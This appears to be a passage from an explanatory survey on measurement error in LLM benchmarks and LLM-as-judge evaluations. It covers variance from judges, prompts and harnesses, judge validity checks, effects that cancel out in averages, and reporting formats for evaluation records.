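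| Source of error | Variance | 100 items, 1 judge | 400 items, 1 judge | 100 items, 4 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System × item | 400 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| System × prompt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System × judge | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Repetitions and everything else | 300 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 18 | 12.75 | 9 |
| Gap needed, in points | | 11.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 |

The last two designs need the same number of judgements, but the one with four judges is more precise. With one judge and one prompt, the necessary gap would be at least 9.2 points even with unlimited items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) emphasises this limit because people who run benchmarks tend to respond to noise by adding items, which does not reduce the system-by-judge term. Repetition helps even less here, since running every item twice in the first design would lower the gap only from 11.8 to 11.3 points.

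### Hidden measurement error

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied this method to real benchmarks. One was AILuminate, a safety test from MLCommons, an industry body that also funded the research. Three LLM judges decided whether each of 141 answers from four models was safe, eight times under each of five wordings of the instructions.

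Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. Interactions between judges and items added 16.7%, and interactions between judges and wordings added 12.4%. The wording itself contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings once each would cut the standard error by 49%, but would require nine times as many judgments as one judge and one wording. The full design required 120 times as many but reduced the error only slightly more.

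These percentages are not evidence that the judges favoured particular companies. A judge that scores every model more strictly contributes to the 43.8% without changing any ranking. Messing also acknowledges that the analysis leaves out interactions between the tested model and the judge, which a test for favouritism has to measure.

On MMLU, which uses an answer key rather than judges, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and the prompt terms for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for an answer letter, because many replies ran past the length limit. If those replies had counted as wrong, the share due to prompts would have risen to 70%. A variance study therefore describes only the range of prompts the researcher chose.

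Messing's third data set was a sample of 4,676 Chatbot Arena contests with human votes. Three LLM judges scored each contest under five wordings. Messing then simulated a tester who uses only one judge and one wording and reports an ordinary 95% confidence interval. With 100 contests, these intervals contained the average over all 15 combinations about 95% of the time. With 2,000 contests, they contained it only 78% of the time, because more data narrowed the interval around that one combination's average. Averaging over judges and wordings also raised agreement with the human voters, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated replies from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared replies directly.

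The approach also works for harnesses. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Intervals that also accounted for this interaction and the choice of tasks separated none of the pairs. These wider intervals suit claims about models in general, but are wider than necessary for someone who will use only one harness.

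### Whether two judges measure the same quality

A panel of judges can agree closely and still measure something other than what the rubric describes. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The tester measures at least two traits in at least two ways and calculates the correlation between every pair of measurements. (A "method" in their sense is a way of measuring, so it belongs to the protocol.)

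Suppose people and an LLM both rate 60 advertisements for clarity and originality. Each figure in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between a measurement and a repeat of it.

| | Clarity, people | Originality, people | Clarity, LLM | Originality, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, people | (0.85) | | | |
| Originality, people | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
| Clarity, LLM | 0.45 | 0.28 | (0.95) | |
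| Originality, LLM | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | (0.94) |

If both procedures work, measurements of the same trait should agree better than measurements of different traits. The people's marks and the LLM's correlate at only 0.45 on clarity and 0.40 on originality, while the LLM's own marks for the two traits correlate at 0.80. The LLM seems to be giving each advertisement one general mark and reporting it for both traits. Random noise can't explain its weak agreement with people, because the reliabilities are high.

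If clear advertisements really tended to be original, the people's ratings of the two traits should also correlate strongly, but they correlate at only 0.35. This matrix cannot rule out that the people are the ones who are wrong. It also cannot detect a uniform shift, because all the correlations would stay the same if the LLM took half a mark off every advertisement.

### When nobody can submit the same thing twice

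Some suspicions are hard to test with identical submissions. An outsider cannot enter a company's unreleased model under another name, and removing a text's style changes the text. In such cases, the tester has to compare different submissions and control for quality, either by matching submissions of equal quality or by adding a measure of quality to the statistical model.

Either approach is only as accurate as its measure of quality. Suppose a fair judge marks texts from A and B, and A's texts are one mark better on average. The tester adjusts for quality using ratings whose reliability within each source is 0.8. Because the ratings are noisy, the adjustment removes only 80% of the gap, and the fair judge appears to favour A by 0.2 of a mark. If that reliability came from averaging five raters, averaging twenty would raise it to about 0.94 and reduce the false bias to about 0.06.

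Matching has the same weakness. When A's texts are better overall, a pair with equal ratings likely contains a text from A that was rated too low by chance and one from B that was rated too high. An accurate judge will then prefer A's text more often than not. Matching works much better when the tester also randomly assigns something within each pair, as Chae and colleagues did with their "own" and "another model" labels.

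The people or models who rate quality must also be free of the bias being tested. If they share the judge's dislike of B's style, adjusting for their ratings will remove the effect the tester is looking for.

### Effects that cancel out

An average can also hide a dependence that helps some submissions and hurts others, as happened with Sonnet's marks in Popov's filename experiment. If a label changes the scores of four texts by +0.6, −0.5, +0.4 and −0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1, the average effect is zero and a test of the average will not detect the dependence.

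A test of the individual effects does detect an effect of the label. Dividing each effect by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them gives 36 + 25 + 16 + 25 = 102. If the label had no effect on any text, this sum would average 4 and exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty. The test requires enough ratings of each text to estimate the label's effect on that text, so collecting only a few ratings for each of many texts makes effects that cancel out harder to detect.

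*CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's benchmark scores vary with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Song and colleagues gave 13 models the same questions from GPQA, TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro under ten system prompts, which asked for things like brevity, caution or a bare answer letter. For each model, they averaged the three benchmark scores under each prompt, then calculated the standard deviation of the ten averages. This deviation ranged from 0.63 points for Seed 1.6 Flash to 2.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They graded the most stable quarter of the models AAA and the least stable BBB.

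No prompt made the questions much easier or harder for the models as a group, so a tester who looked only at each prompt's average effect would have missed the differences between models. Combining the benchmarks hid even more variation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 77% on MMLU-Pro under the first prompt and 45% under the eighth, while its GPQA score rose from 45% to 62%. Its overall average fell only from 67.0% to 63.3%, although its MMLU-Pro scores had a standard deviation of 11.07 points.

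The grades are less certain than they look. Song and colleagues don't report running any prompt twice, so their standard deviations include run-to-run noise. The scores are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 questions per benchmark. If a model had an even chance of getting each of 60 of the 300 questions right, and its other answers never changed, rerunning one prompt would produce a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the cut-off for an AAA grade. Ten prompts also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For a model at the median of 1.57, the 95% interval is about 1.1 to 2.9, which spans all four grades. Neither problem can explain a fall from 77% to 45%.

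Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, looked for cancellation in benchmarks for programs that diagnose faults in large online services. On one benchmark, CausalRCA scored 3 percentage points lower than RCD overall. It scored 7.5 and 4.8 points higher on two of the benchmark's three applications and 21.3 points lower on the third.

They compared each program's overall lead with the standard deviation of that lead across the applications or scenarios in a benchmark. Of 15 leads larger than this spread, 14 held in every application or scenario. Of 8 smaller leads, 6 reversed in at least one. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. With only three applications, no single result can lie more than 1.155 standard deviations from the average, so a lead larger than that cannot reverse. The comparison also did not help predict results on a system left out of the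 calculation. The program that ranked higher on the other systems did worse on the omitted one in 4 of 19 cases where its lead exceeded the spread, and in 4 of 17 where it did not. The spread is therefore useful for describing the systems already tested, but a poor guide to new ones.

Hu and colleagues also found a failure that none of the six tests is designed to catch. After a software library update, CausalRCA crashed on every case they checked, but its code hid the error and returned the possible causes in the order they appeared in the input file. The benchmark scored this list like any other answer. Shuffling the input columns exposes the fault, because the order of the answer changes with them.

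### What testers have to record

Outsiders can run few of these tests with only a published average. They need the answers to re-score them, each judge's individual marks to separate the effects of judges from those of sources, and the date and round of every submission to look for drift. They also need to know what the judge saw besides the text.

In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for such records and have built a public database around it. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks.

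| Block | What it records | What outsiders can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether they developed the model | Comparing developers' scores with independent ones |
| Model | Model name, and the service or software that ran it | Comparing providers |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature and stop sequences | Comparing protocols |
| Results | Metric, scale, direction and uncertainty | Power calculations and equivalence tests |
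| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, answers, reference answers and scores | Re-scoring, and splitting variance among items |

Tests for dependence on the submitter need further details, such as the labels judges saw and the number of earlier attempts. A tester could record these in the format's field for additional details. Contributors can leave most fields blank, which lets the database include old results but limits what anyone can learn from them.

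By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results in 31 original formats. The service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of the results. Batzner and colleagues found that the temperature was available in only 23% of records on average when they weighted the formats equally.

The more complete records have explained some discrepancies. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from Stanford's HELM collection and compared the results with the official ones answer by answer. On one test, the two runs had no questions in common because the data had been reordered, so the same instructions selected different questions. On another, the official answers from the Pythia model were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On a third, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models'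 answers.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used the same format to examine about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there is usually no second result to compare. Several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling noise, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, and the missing settings make it hard to explain the others. Developers' own reports were the least complete. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers none.
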